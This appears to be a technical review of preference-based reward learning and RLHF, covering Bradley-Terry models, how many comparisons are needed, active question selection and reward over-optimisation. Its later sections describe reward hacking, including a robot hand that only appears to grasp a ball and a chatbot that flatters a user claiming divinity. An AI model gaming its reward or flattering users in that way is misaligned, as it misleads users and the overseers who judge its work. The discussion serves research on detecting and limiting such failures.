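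The distinction also affects what a chatbot's score means in a long conversation. If labellers judge by total reward, the score covers only the current answer, and a system should add up the scores of all its answers. If they judge by regret, the score already accounts for where the conversation can go next, so the system should choose the highest-scoring answer at each turn. Developers generally do this, and the paper argues that regret justifies the practice better than summed reward does.

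Another reply is to change how people answer rather than the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed some participants each clip's total reward or regret, and trained others to calculate one of the two. Both interventions brought people's answers closer to the intended model. Rewording the question had a less consistent effect. Participants trained to use total reward on one task kept using it when they judged another, but those trained to use regret did not, possibly because calculating it had tired them.

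These results suggest that instructions partly determine what a learned score measures. Christiano's raters had to choose the clip in which better things happened, which is close to being told to judge by total reward. But getting people's answers to fit a model more closely doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. In the experiment where people trained and answered on the same task, those taught to use total reward followed that model more closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly.

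Regret is one alternative, and a model based on the change in expected return is another. When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly, and people may judge the outcome instead of the decision. Good luck counts in the agent's favour under the expected-return model but not under regret. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related model in 2024 that doesn't assume the person knows the best policy.

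### Is Bradley–Terry needed if only the order matters?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language models doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any function that ranks them correctly is enough. Bradley–Terry achieves this, but it also involves estimating the probabilities accurately, which may be harder.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The score is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. They compared this with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets, and concluded that classification is workable and more flexible.

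The classifier scores each answer without using the other answer in the pair, so its score reflects how often an answer would be preferred to a randomly chosen one. This is reasonable if the pairs are random. It would fit INRIA's method badly, because that method compared every new demonstration with the best one so far, and a good demonstration could easily lose.

Some uses of a score also depend on its scale, so for these a method has to justify the scale as well as the order. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 2, while another writes answers that score 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Cubing the scores keeps all the answers in the same order but changes the averages to 8 and 13.5, so the second policy now looks better. A policy free to write the best answer every time would avoid this problem, but a KL penalty restricts that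 freedom. A similar problem arises for the delivery van and the robots whenever scores are added up over steps, because the sum depends on the size of each step's score.

Sun and colleagues also defend Bradley–Terry by proving that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained with it learns the true differences in reward as the number of comparisons grows. The possible error in a difference is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is close to the probability of the preferred answer winning. This factor is 4 for an even contest and 101 when one answer wins 99% of the time, so large differences in score are much less certain than small ones. The theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. These could determine the shift in scores between prompts, which ordinary data leave undetermined, but labellers would have to compare answers to different questions.

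Later work has tended to generalise Bradley–Terry without abandoning it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case within a broader family of probabilistic reward models, and the special case holds only under particular assumptions about the distribution of rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. In robotics, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that annotators contradict each other and sometimes answer the same question differently at different times. Its reward model combines the scores of four specialised parts, but is still trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

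## Why did neural reward models need more comparisons, and how were the comparisons chosen?

The European groups usually taught a task with a few dozen comparisons or fewer, while the 2017 method used hundreds or thousands. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues report that standard test problems such as mountain car and the pendulum swing-up usually require 5 to 40 comparisons. The table compares some of the older experiments with those of 2017.

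| Task | Input to the score | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (INRIA, 2014) | 9 features | 2 | Program |
| Approaching another robot (INRIA, 2013) | 16 features | 5 | The researchers |
| Pendulum swing-up (Darmstadt, 2016) | 700 features | Up to 41 | Program |
| Chess (Darmstadt, 2012 and 2015) | 15 features | 2.12 million | Annotators of professional games |
| Simulated robots (OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) | Robot's measurements and actions | 700 | Mostly contractors |
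| Atari games (OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) | Screen images | 5,500 | Contractors |

The chess result shows that a short list of features doesn't guarantee a small number of comparisons. Wirth and Fürnkranz converted the symbols that commentators attach to moves and positions in game databases into preferences. With 2.12 million of these, their program came close to a near-optimal hand-written evaluation function. The preferences were noisy, and the function had to estimate from a single position how the rest of the game would go, which is harder than scoring one step of a run. Nobody had to spend extra time providing the preferences, because the commentary already existed.

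### Comparisons and hours

Much of the gap between 40 comparisons and 5,500 comes from differences in the tasks rather than from neural networks. The INRIA experiments that Christiano and colleagues cite used small grid-like problems or machines with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 robots had dozens. The 2017 experiments included a cartpole task as an example of the problems in earlier work, but the smallest number of comparisons they report is 350, whereas INRIA's robot needed only two. Nobody tried the network with 20 or 50 comparisons, so 350 is the number allotted, and fewer might have been enough.

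Flaws in the human answers might explain why neural reward models needed twice as many comparisons, but not a hundred times as many, since human answers in 2017 were mostly at least half as efficient as a program's perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human answers were less efficient because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which left many answers concentrated on a narrow range of situations.

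The length of what people watched matters more, because INRIA's experts judged whole demonstrations instead of short clips. If Christiano and colleagues are right that a hundred times as many comparisons took less than ten times as much human time, an INRIA comparison must have taken more than ten times as long as one of theirs. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so an INRIA comparison would have taken at least half a minute, which is plausible for someone watching a robot complete a run. But programs gave most of the answers in the INRIA papers, so the human time for those papers is a guess. For the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues measured between 30 minutes and five hours of human time each.

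By then there was also less reason to economise on comparisons. Five hours of feedback cost about as much as the computing for an Atari run, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in comparisons would bring diminishing returns. That reasoning depends on cheap raters, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who compares treatments, or to a robot whose owner will answer ten questions but not a thousand.

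### What fixed features save and what they cost

With fixed features, the comparisons only have to determine the weights. In INRIA's cartpole task, one of the nine features already represented near-perfect balance, so whoever chose the features had supplied most of the information needed for the score before the first comparison.

The features may leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot also dislikes noise, but the only features are area and collisions. Two runs each clean 9 square metres with one collision, but one is much louder. Their feature vectors are identical, so the model gives each run a 50% chance of winning whatever the weights, and more comparisons can't change that. They could even do harm if loud runs also tend to clean more floor, because the owner's dislike of noise would lower the weight on area and the robot would learn to clean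 less.

Wirth and colleagues describe the usual practice of defining the features in advance as "shifting the problem to the user". They write that producing a suitable short list requires expert knowledge and may be impossible, and that many tasks need a long list to get an acceptable policy. Non-linear utilities are easier to apply but harder to learn, so they may need more comparisons or more trajectories.

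The figures don't support the number of weights as the reason neural reward models needed more comparisons. The Darmstadt swing-up had 700 weights and at most 41 answers, or about 17 weights per answer. The Atari network had more than 60,000 weights and 5,500 answers, or about 11 per answer.

The two methods differ in how much they assume about which states are similar. Darmstadt's radial basis functions give nearby states nearly the same features, so an answer about one pendulum angle also affects the scores of similar angles. A network that starts with random weights has no built-in measure of which Atari screens are similar in ways that matter to the game. Two screens can differ in thousands of pixels and be equivalent for play, while a change of a few pixels can determine whether the player survives. The network has to learn this from the same answers it uses to learn what people prefer.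 Reward models for text avoid much of this extra learning because they start from a pretrained language model.

### How many comparisons does a linear reward need?

For linear rewards there is a theory of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights $\theta^*$, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. As before, $x_i$ is the feature difference in comparison $i$. After $n$ comparisons, the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

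$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left((\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top x_i\right)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each term $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top x_i$ is the error in one predicted utility difference, so the left side is the typical error over the pairs that people compared. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $d$ or $n$. A bound of the same form holds for trajectories, with the features added up over the steps.

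Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many comparisons. The number needed also grows with the number of features, almost in proportion once there are many. At 95% confidence, going from 9 features to 900 takes about 75 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, if $C$ stays the same. A longer list of features could therefore produce, by itself, a gap like the one between the European experiments and those of 2017.

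The bound is a guarantee for unfavourable cases, though, and results can be much better in practice. It guarantees almost nothing for 700 features and 41 answers, yet the Darmstadt agent still made progress on the swing-up. The agent can learn without accurate weights for every feature, as long as the score ranks the behaviour it can currently produce well enough to show which way to improve.

The choice of pairs also matters, because the bound covers only pairs like those that people compared. Suppose people compare answers A and B a thousand times and compare answer C only once, when it beats A by luck. The best-fitting weights may then give C the highest score, and a policy that always picks the highest score will pick C. Another thousand comparisons of A and B won't correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a policy can fall short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average,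 however many comparisons there are. Their remedy is to lower the scores of options that the comparisons hardly cover. The policy's shortfall then shrinks at the same rate as the error above, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

How the algorithm uses the answers also matters. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this method and the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a whole, both converge to the correct weights as the number of rankings grows. But for the same large number of rankings, the Plackett–Luce estimate varies less, so splitting fails to use some of the information the labellers provided.

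The bound assumes the features are given, so it doesn't count the comparisons needed to learn them, which are the extra comparisons that neural reward models need. It also assumes the pairs are given. Guarantees for algorithms that choose which pairs to compare were rare for a long time. In their 2022 review, Abdelkareem and colleagues knew of only one method, PEPS, with a guarantee on the number of comparisons. PEPS doesn't use features to generalize from one state to another, and the number of comparisons its guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of states.

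### Choosing the next question

INRIA's 2014 robot chose demonstrations by their expected utility of selection, while the Darmstadt agent showed its highest-scoring trajectory, whether or not the outcome of the comparison was uncertain. In 2012, Wilson's group had tried choosing two policies that produced very different trajectories, and also choosing the pair whose comparison would change the posterior most.

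In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by measuring disagreement among three reward networks. They trained each network on a random sample of people's answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times in a network's sample and others not at all. A program then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as were needed, had every network predict which clip people would prefer in each pair, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

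The three networks can all be uncertain about an answer without disagreeing. Suppose they give the first clip of one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, and all give the first clip of another pair a 50% chance. The average is 50% for both pairs, but only the predictions for the first pair have any variance. For the second pair, all three networks rate the clips as equally good, so an answer would probably teach them little.

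Choosing comparisons by disagreement also ignores whether the answer would be useful. The networks may disagree about which of two very bad runs of the cleaning robot is worse, one with twelve collisions or one that never left its charger. Such a question has no value under the expected utility of selection, because neither run will replace the best one so far. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and write that a question should ideally be chosen by the expected value of its information, citing INRIA's 2012 paper.

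They don't explain why they didn't do this, but it would have taken a great deal of computation. INRIA could average its weight vectors into one and solve a fairly small reinforcement learning problem for each candidate. With neural networks, averaging several sets of weights generally doesn't produce a useful network, and training one Atari policy took about a day. Wirth and colleagues point out that a method like INRIA's, which fully optimises its criterion before every question, needs fewer questions but may need many more trajectories. Early in training, it can waste them on poor behaviour that an earlier question would have ruled out. The Darmstadt and 2017 methods instead updated the policy only once before each question.

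### Did choosing by disagreement help?

Christiano and colleagues tested their rule by replacing it with random choice and retraining the agents on synthetic answers, with 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. The curves average only five runs per robot task and three per game, so small differences are weak evidence, but the results don't support the rule in general.

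There are several possible reasons, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. The pairs they disagree on most may show odd behaviour that the agent will soon abandon. When a program selects many pairs at once, they may all test the same point.

Later evidence was more favourable. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing comparisons on a simulated four-legged robot, using PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 method. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble of networks disagreed worked better than choosing at random. So did a simpler rule, which chose pairs where a single network gave each option a nearly equal chance of being preferred. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible brought no improvement and took longer to compute.

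The rules that selected pairs the model was uncertain about also led to more ties from the simulated teacher than the other rules, but still produced better agents. A tie is informative when the model's prediction for the pair was uncertain or wrong.

PEBBLE differs from the 2017 method in ways that may have helped. Before the first question, its agent practises reaching as many different states as it can, so people don't have to start by comparing the twitches of an untrained robot. It also keeps its past experience and recomputes the rewards whenever the reward model changes, much as the Darmstadt method did in 2016. Lee and colleagues tested the selection rules in detail on only one type of robot, and found that the effects of design choices like these vary from task to task. The timing of the questions seems to matter less. Asking more of them early, as in 2017, or late brought no large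 gain over an even schedule in most of their tasks.

### Experimental design on a network's last layer

Statisticians had studied how to choose informative observations for logistic regression long before anyone trained a reward model. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply their methods to language models. They treat a reward network's learned features as fixed for the moment, so that fitting its last layer is logistic regression. The Fisher information then measures how much a set of comparisons reveals about the last layer's weights:

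$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. A comparison contributes a lot if the two items differ greatly in their features and if the result is hard to predict. These two aims conflict, because items with very different features often have very different scores. As Shen and colleagues remark, a match between a chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either.

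Under their preferred rule, D-optimality, the program chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. Roughly, this makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The cleaning robot has two weights, currently estimated at 0.5 per square metre and −1 per collision. Its owner has already compared run A with run B, which differ by 4 square metres and 4 collisions. The table shows four pairs that the program could ask about next.

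| First run compared with second | Chance that the first run wins | Determinant after asking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m² less, 2 fewer collisions | 73% | 0 |
| 2 m² more, 1 more collision | 50% | 0.42 |
| 3 m² more, 1 more collision | 62% | 1.58 |
| 10 m² more, same collisions | 99% | 1.12 |

Trading 2 square metres for 2 collisions tests the same exchange rate as A against B, so it gives no information in a new direction. A rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain answer would choose the evenly matched runs, which differ little. A rule that picks the largest difference in score would choose the pair in which one run has 10 extra square metres, although the owner's answer is almost certain. D-optimality chooses runs C and A, which differ by 3 square metres and one collision.

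Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two public datasets of requests to chatbots, with features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs from some 20,000 candidates, and retrained the whole reward network. Reward models ranked new answers more accurately and consistently when the pairs were chosen by D-optimality, or by a version of it that also counts the information in earlier comparisons, than when they were chosen by the other rules. Both rules worked better with smaller batches, which are closer to the single questions INRIA's robot asked. Under most rules, the reward models also learned faster when a pair could contain answers to different prompts, which labellers for language models don't normally compare.

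Existing reward models gave all the answers in these tests, so the results don't show how well the rules would work with tired or inconsistent people. The approach also depends on the quality of the features. The reward network was small, and its input came from a language model that stayed fixed while the network learned from the comparisons. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method works because such input is already close to what a linear score needs. The last layer of an Atari network with random initial weights would be a poor guide to which comparisons are informative.

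D-optimality is close to the older Bayesian methods because, when the posterior over the weights is roughly normal, maximising the determinant is the same as making the posterior as narrow as possible. INRIA's criterion was more selective, since learning about the weights counted only if it could lead to better behaviour.

### Sampling from the posterior again

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, return to whole trajectories, a linear utility and a posterior. Their algorithm, PSPL, starts with a normal distribution over the weights and another distribution over the effects of each action, and updates both with any comparisons that already exist. Each round then has four steps:

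1. Draw two complete guesses from the posterior, each consisting of a set of weights and a set of next-state probabilities.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory was better.
4. Update both distributions.

While the posterior is broad, the two guesses usually lead to different behaviour, and the answer helps to decide between them. As the posterior narrows, both policies approach the best one. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to measure separately how useful a question is. In 2012, Wilson's group also drew two policies at a time, but from a distribution over policies.

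Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, and it starts lower if the existing comparisons already point to a good policy. This is the first Bayesian guarantee of its kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, but a faster, approximate version of the method outperformed earlier methods on simulated control tasks and image generation.

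The model of the rater includes two sources of error. A rater may answer carelessly, which is represented by $\beta$ in the Luce–Shepard rule, or may answer carefully but with a mistaken idea of what the reward should be. Repeating a question can average out careless errors, but it can't correct a mistaken idea.

Agnihotri and colleagues also say that active questioning is rare in RLHF partly because developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches and train the reward model afterwards. They even call online active learning infeasible in practice. Shen and colleagues retrained a small network on fixed features with 10,000 answers in a few minutes, which suggests that computing time needn't be the obstacle, at least for networks of that kind. A company that sends its questions to hundreds of labellers at once may still find it easier to pay for more answers than to wait for each batch.

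### Learning the features before asking anything

Another way to use fewer comparisons is to learn the features from behaviour that nobody has judged. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, do this with recorded trajectories. Without any rewards or comparisons, their method, FB-PbRL, first learns to predict which states an agent will visit later if it takes a given action now. In the process, it gives each state a feature vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, and trains a family of policies for different possible goals.

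After learning the features, the method averages them over each segment and uses the logistic loss to fit a weighted sum of these averages to the comparisons. This problem is convex as long as the features stay fixed, as it would have been in the work at INRIA or Darmstadt. The fitted weight vector also selects a policy from the family, so the agent doesn't have to start reinforcement learning from scratch. Under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, this vector is equivalent to a linear reward on the learned features, although they describe the method as doing without a reward model.

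The tests covered a version with fixed features and a full version in which the comparisons also adjust the features. In the main tests, a program supplied 2,000 comparisons per task. The table gives average scores, out of 1,000, on two groups of four tasks. OPRL, which trains a reward model and chooses its own questions, had the best average of the older methods in both groups.

| Tasks | OPRL | Fixed features | Adjusted features |
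|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Moving a point to a target | 338 | 69 | 571 |

On the walker, a linear score on general-purpose features did twice as well as the older method. On the point-moving tasks it failed almost completely, and it recovered only when the comparisons were also used to adjust the features. Even then, the agent hardly ever reached one of the four targets. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recordings, which seldom visited that target's part of the space. Features learned in advance can therefore fail to represent what the task requires, just as features chosen by hand can.

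Far fewer comparisons can be enough when the features suit the task. On a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the full method's performance by only about 10%. Results were more modest on three manipulation datasets with human preferences, where the method clearly beat the best earlier method on one, roughly matched it on another and did slightly worse on the third.

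Two hundred comparisons for a four-legged robot is still several times the European range, but fewer than the 350 of the smallest 2017 experiments. The method needs a large stock of recorded movement to work with fewer comparisons, much as INRIA's cartpole experiment needed 33,000 transitions to work with two questions.

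## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned score?

Every score fitted to comparisons contains errors, and optimisation makes them matter more. A behaviour can get a high score because the person would like it or because the function overestimates its value, and an agent that searches for high scores finds both kinds. The harm depends on how large the function's errors can be for behaviour that nobody has compared.

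### How wrong can a linear utility be?

If the features are right, the error of a linear utility has a limit. The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that a policy's average return is $\theta^\top\psi(\pi)$, where $\psi(\pi)$ is its average sum of features. They showed that an agent whose feature sums nearly match an expert's earns nearly the same return, even if nobody knows the expert's weights. The same inequality limits the effect of wrong weights. If $\theta^*$ is the person's weight vector and $\hat\theta$ the learned one, then for every policy

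$$\left|\hat\theta^\top\psi(\pi) - \theta^{*\top}\psi(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert\,\lVert\psi(\pi)\rVert.$$

The error in the score is at most the length of the error in the weights times the length of the feature sum.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values a square metre at 0.5 points and a collision at −1, but the robot has learned 0.6 and −0.9. The error in the weights has length 0.14. For a run with 20 square metres and 15 collisions, the feature vector has length 25, so the score can be wrong by at most about 3.5 points. The learned score is −1.5 and the true score is −5, so the actual error is 3.5. The limit holds even if the owner has never seen a run like this one.

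It also limits what a perfect search can lose. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned score and $\pi^*$ the highest true score, then

$$\theta^{*\top}\psi(\pi^*) - \theta^{*\top}\psi(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert\,\lVert\psi(\pi^*) - \psi(\hat\pi)\rVert.$$

INRIA's features were the shares of time spent in each state. If each time step counts towards only one state, no feature vector is longer than 1, so the error in the weights alone limits the error in any behaviour's score.

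The inequality doesn't rule out exploitation. Suppose the robot finds it can clean an extra 1.6 square metres each time it scrapes along a cupboard. Each scrape then raises the learned score by 0.06 points but lowers the true score, which uses the owner's weights, by 0.2. Both changes grow only in proportion to the number of scrapes, so ten scrapes raise the learned score by 0.6 and lower the true score by 2.

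The weights must also be nearly right in every direction of weight space. If each extra square metre in the compared runs came with exactly one extra collision, the answers would determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 5 and −5.5 would then fit the answers as well as 0.5 and −1.

A neural reward model's error has no comparable limit away from its training data. Its last layer is a weighted sum, so the inequality covers errors in that layer's weights but not in the learned features. Features that are useful for every clip in the training set can be meaningless for an unfamiliar one. Mathematicians can bound how fast a network's output changes with its input, but for large networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful.

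### What if the features leave something out?

The argument for linear utilities assumes that the features cover everything the person cares about. Abbeel and Ng also considered true rewards that equal a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder in each state. In that case, their algorithm loses at most an amount proportional to the largest remainder. They call this graceful degradation, which is accurate if the remainder is small everywhere. But the largest remainder may occur in a state that a policy would reach only under strong optimisation.

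Suppose the robot can turn up its motor. At setting $p$ it cleans $2p$ square metres, worth $p$ points to the owner, and makes noise that takes away $0.1p^2$ points. The features again include area but not noise. The learned weight on area is exactly right.

| Motor setting | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 |

The true score rises at first, peaks at a setting of 5 and then falls without limit, while the learned score keeps rising. According to *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in 2020. When a score covers only some of the things a person values, the best state by that score can be arbitrarily bad for the person. Their proof assumes something like diminishing returns on what the score counts and increasing losses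 in what it omits.

A linear utility can also be exploited. A network that received a sound recording might have learned about the noise. The linear method's errors are predictable within its features, but it cannot account for anything outside them.

### Reward models trained on the wrong behaviour

In a 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers to comparisons at the start of training, so the answers covered only early behaviour. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that endlessly repeated the same sequence of events. The answers were synthetic, so human error didn't cause this. The researchers explained that the agent's situations changed as it learned, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training.

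A linear utility would probably have had the same problem. An untrained agent seldom wins a point in Pong, so comparisons of early clips would have left the weight on winning points almost undetermined. The endless rallies are a reason to collect comparisons later in training, but they are little evidence about neural networks in particular.

McKinney and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the network's effect. They trained a reward model and an agent together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged robot from the 2017 experiments, they varied how much the first agent practised while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice improved the first agent but made the new agent worse. With 8 million steps of practice, most of the compared clips showed good running, and few showed the stages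 an untrained agent has to pass through. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to good behaviour, so its scores guided an untrained agent poorly.

The true reward in HalfCheetah is essentially linear in the measurements the network received, so a weighted sum of those measurements could have represented it. A weighted sum would also have had far fewer ways to score the missing clips wrongly, though this is a guess because nobody compared it with the network.

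The other experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The first agent rarely entered the other room, so the comparisons hardly covered it, and the networks wrongly assigned high rewards to some of its cells. Some new agents did better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward.

A linear utility with one feature per cell also has no information about unvisited cells, so their scores depend on how the algorithm picks the weights. INRIA's ranking SVM gave unseen states a weight of zero. Darmstadt's linear program could give them a weight of 1, the highest allowed, which would attract the agent just as the networks' mistakes did.

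McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward that works only for the agent trained alongside it isn't really a learned reward. In that case, the method has learned a policy, and the reward function helped train it.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a language model's true score changes during optimisation. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them.

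They then optimised against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

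Here $\alpha$ measures how fast the score improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation sets in. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

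Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but going through the same data four times did not. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

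Random error can't explain the fall. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher learned score would always mean a higher true score on average. If the noise and the true score had equal variance, each extra point of learned score would predict an extra half point of true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. The motor example shows the same pattern for a related reason.

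These experiments leave out any difference between what the judge prefers and what people want. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of grasping it. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert writes that comparisons can reinforce such flattery if they give too much weight to being supportive. A better network or a bound on the weights does not help when the comparisons reward the wrong thing.

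Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues used a second reward model, rather than a larger model, as the judge. They split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the second.

### How far is it safe to go?

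Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the original policy satisfies

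$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms come from separate limits. Raising the average of a normal distribution by selection requires a KL divergence that grows with the square of the shift, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy can at best find the best of those. If every answer is relevant, so that $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million raise that limit by less than 40%, to 5.4.

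The rule also suggests how far to let the policy move. The KL allowance $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A smaller allowance leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a judge with 70 billion parameters. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. The trend persisted when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments simulated the policies by choosing among or reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt,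 and nobody has yet tested the rule with reinforcement learning or human judges.

Assuming independent qualities is nearly the opposite of assuming a linear utility, where one comparison changes the estimated score of every answer with similar features. If the features are correct and bounded, and the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, enough comparisons make the linear score safe to optimise without a KL limit. In Aouad's theory, by contrast, the useful KL divergence always depends on the amount of data.

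#### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Averaging several reward models is one defence. In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores from five networks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first agent. If one network in five overrates an unvisited cell by 10 points and the others are right, the average is only 2 points too high.

An ensemble works less well when its networks make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes tests on language models in which ensembles held up better when their members had been pretrained separately, from different random starting points, than when they shared one pretrained model. Even separately pretrained members shared some failures, so the ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking.

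INRIA's posterior had a similar effect for linear utilities because it averaged many plausible weight vectors. Wirth's thesis instead added a bonus for uncertain states. Whether an agent should seek or avoid uncertainty depends on whether anyone will check the result. Exploring an uncertain state is useful if the agent then shows it to the expert, because it gets a correction in the next round. If the reward model is frozen, no correction will come, so the agent should avoid uncertain states.

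Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. The final score then rises by $\beta d\ln k$, so every doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues, who found the same pattern in repeated rounds of RLHF, with slower over-optimisation and diminishing gains. INRIA's robot is the extreme case, since it refitted its utility after every answer.

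### Two limits on changing the policy

The Darmstadt method and RLHF both limit the policy's KL divergence, and the solutions look almost identical. Wirth and colleagues maximised the expected Q-value while keeping the new distribution $p$ within $\varepsilon$ of the previous one, $q$. RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. The best policies are

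$$\text{Darmstadt:}\quad p(s,a) \;\propto\; q(s,a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each formula multiplies an old probability by an exponential of how good the option is. Dividing the right-hand side of the RLHF formula by $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, makes the probabilities sum to one.

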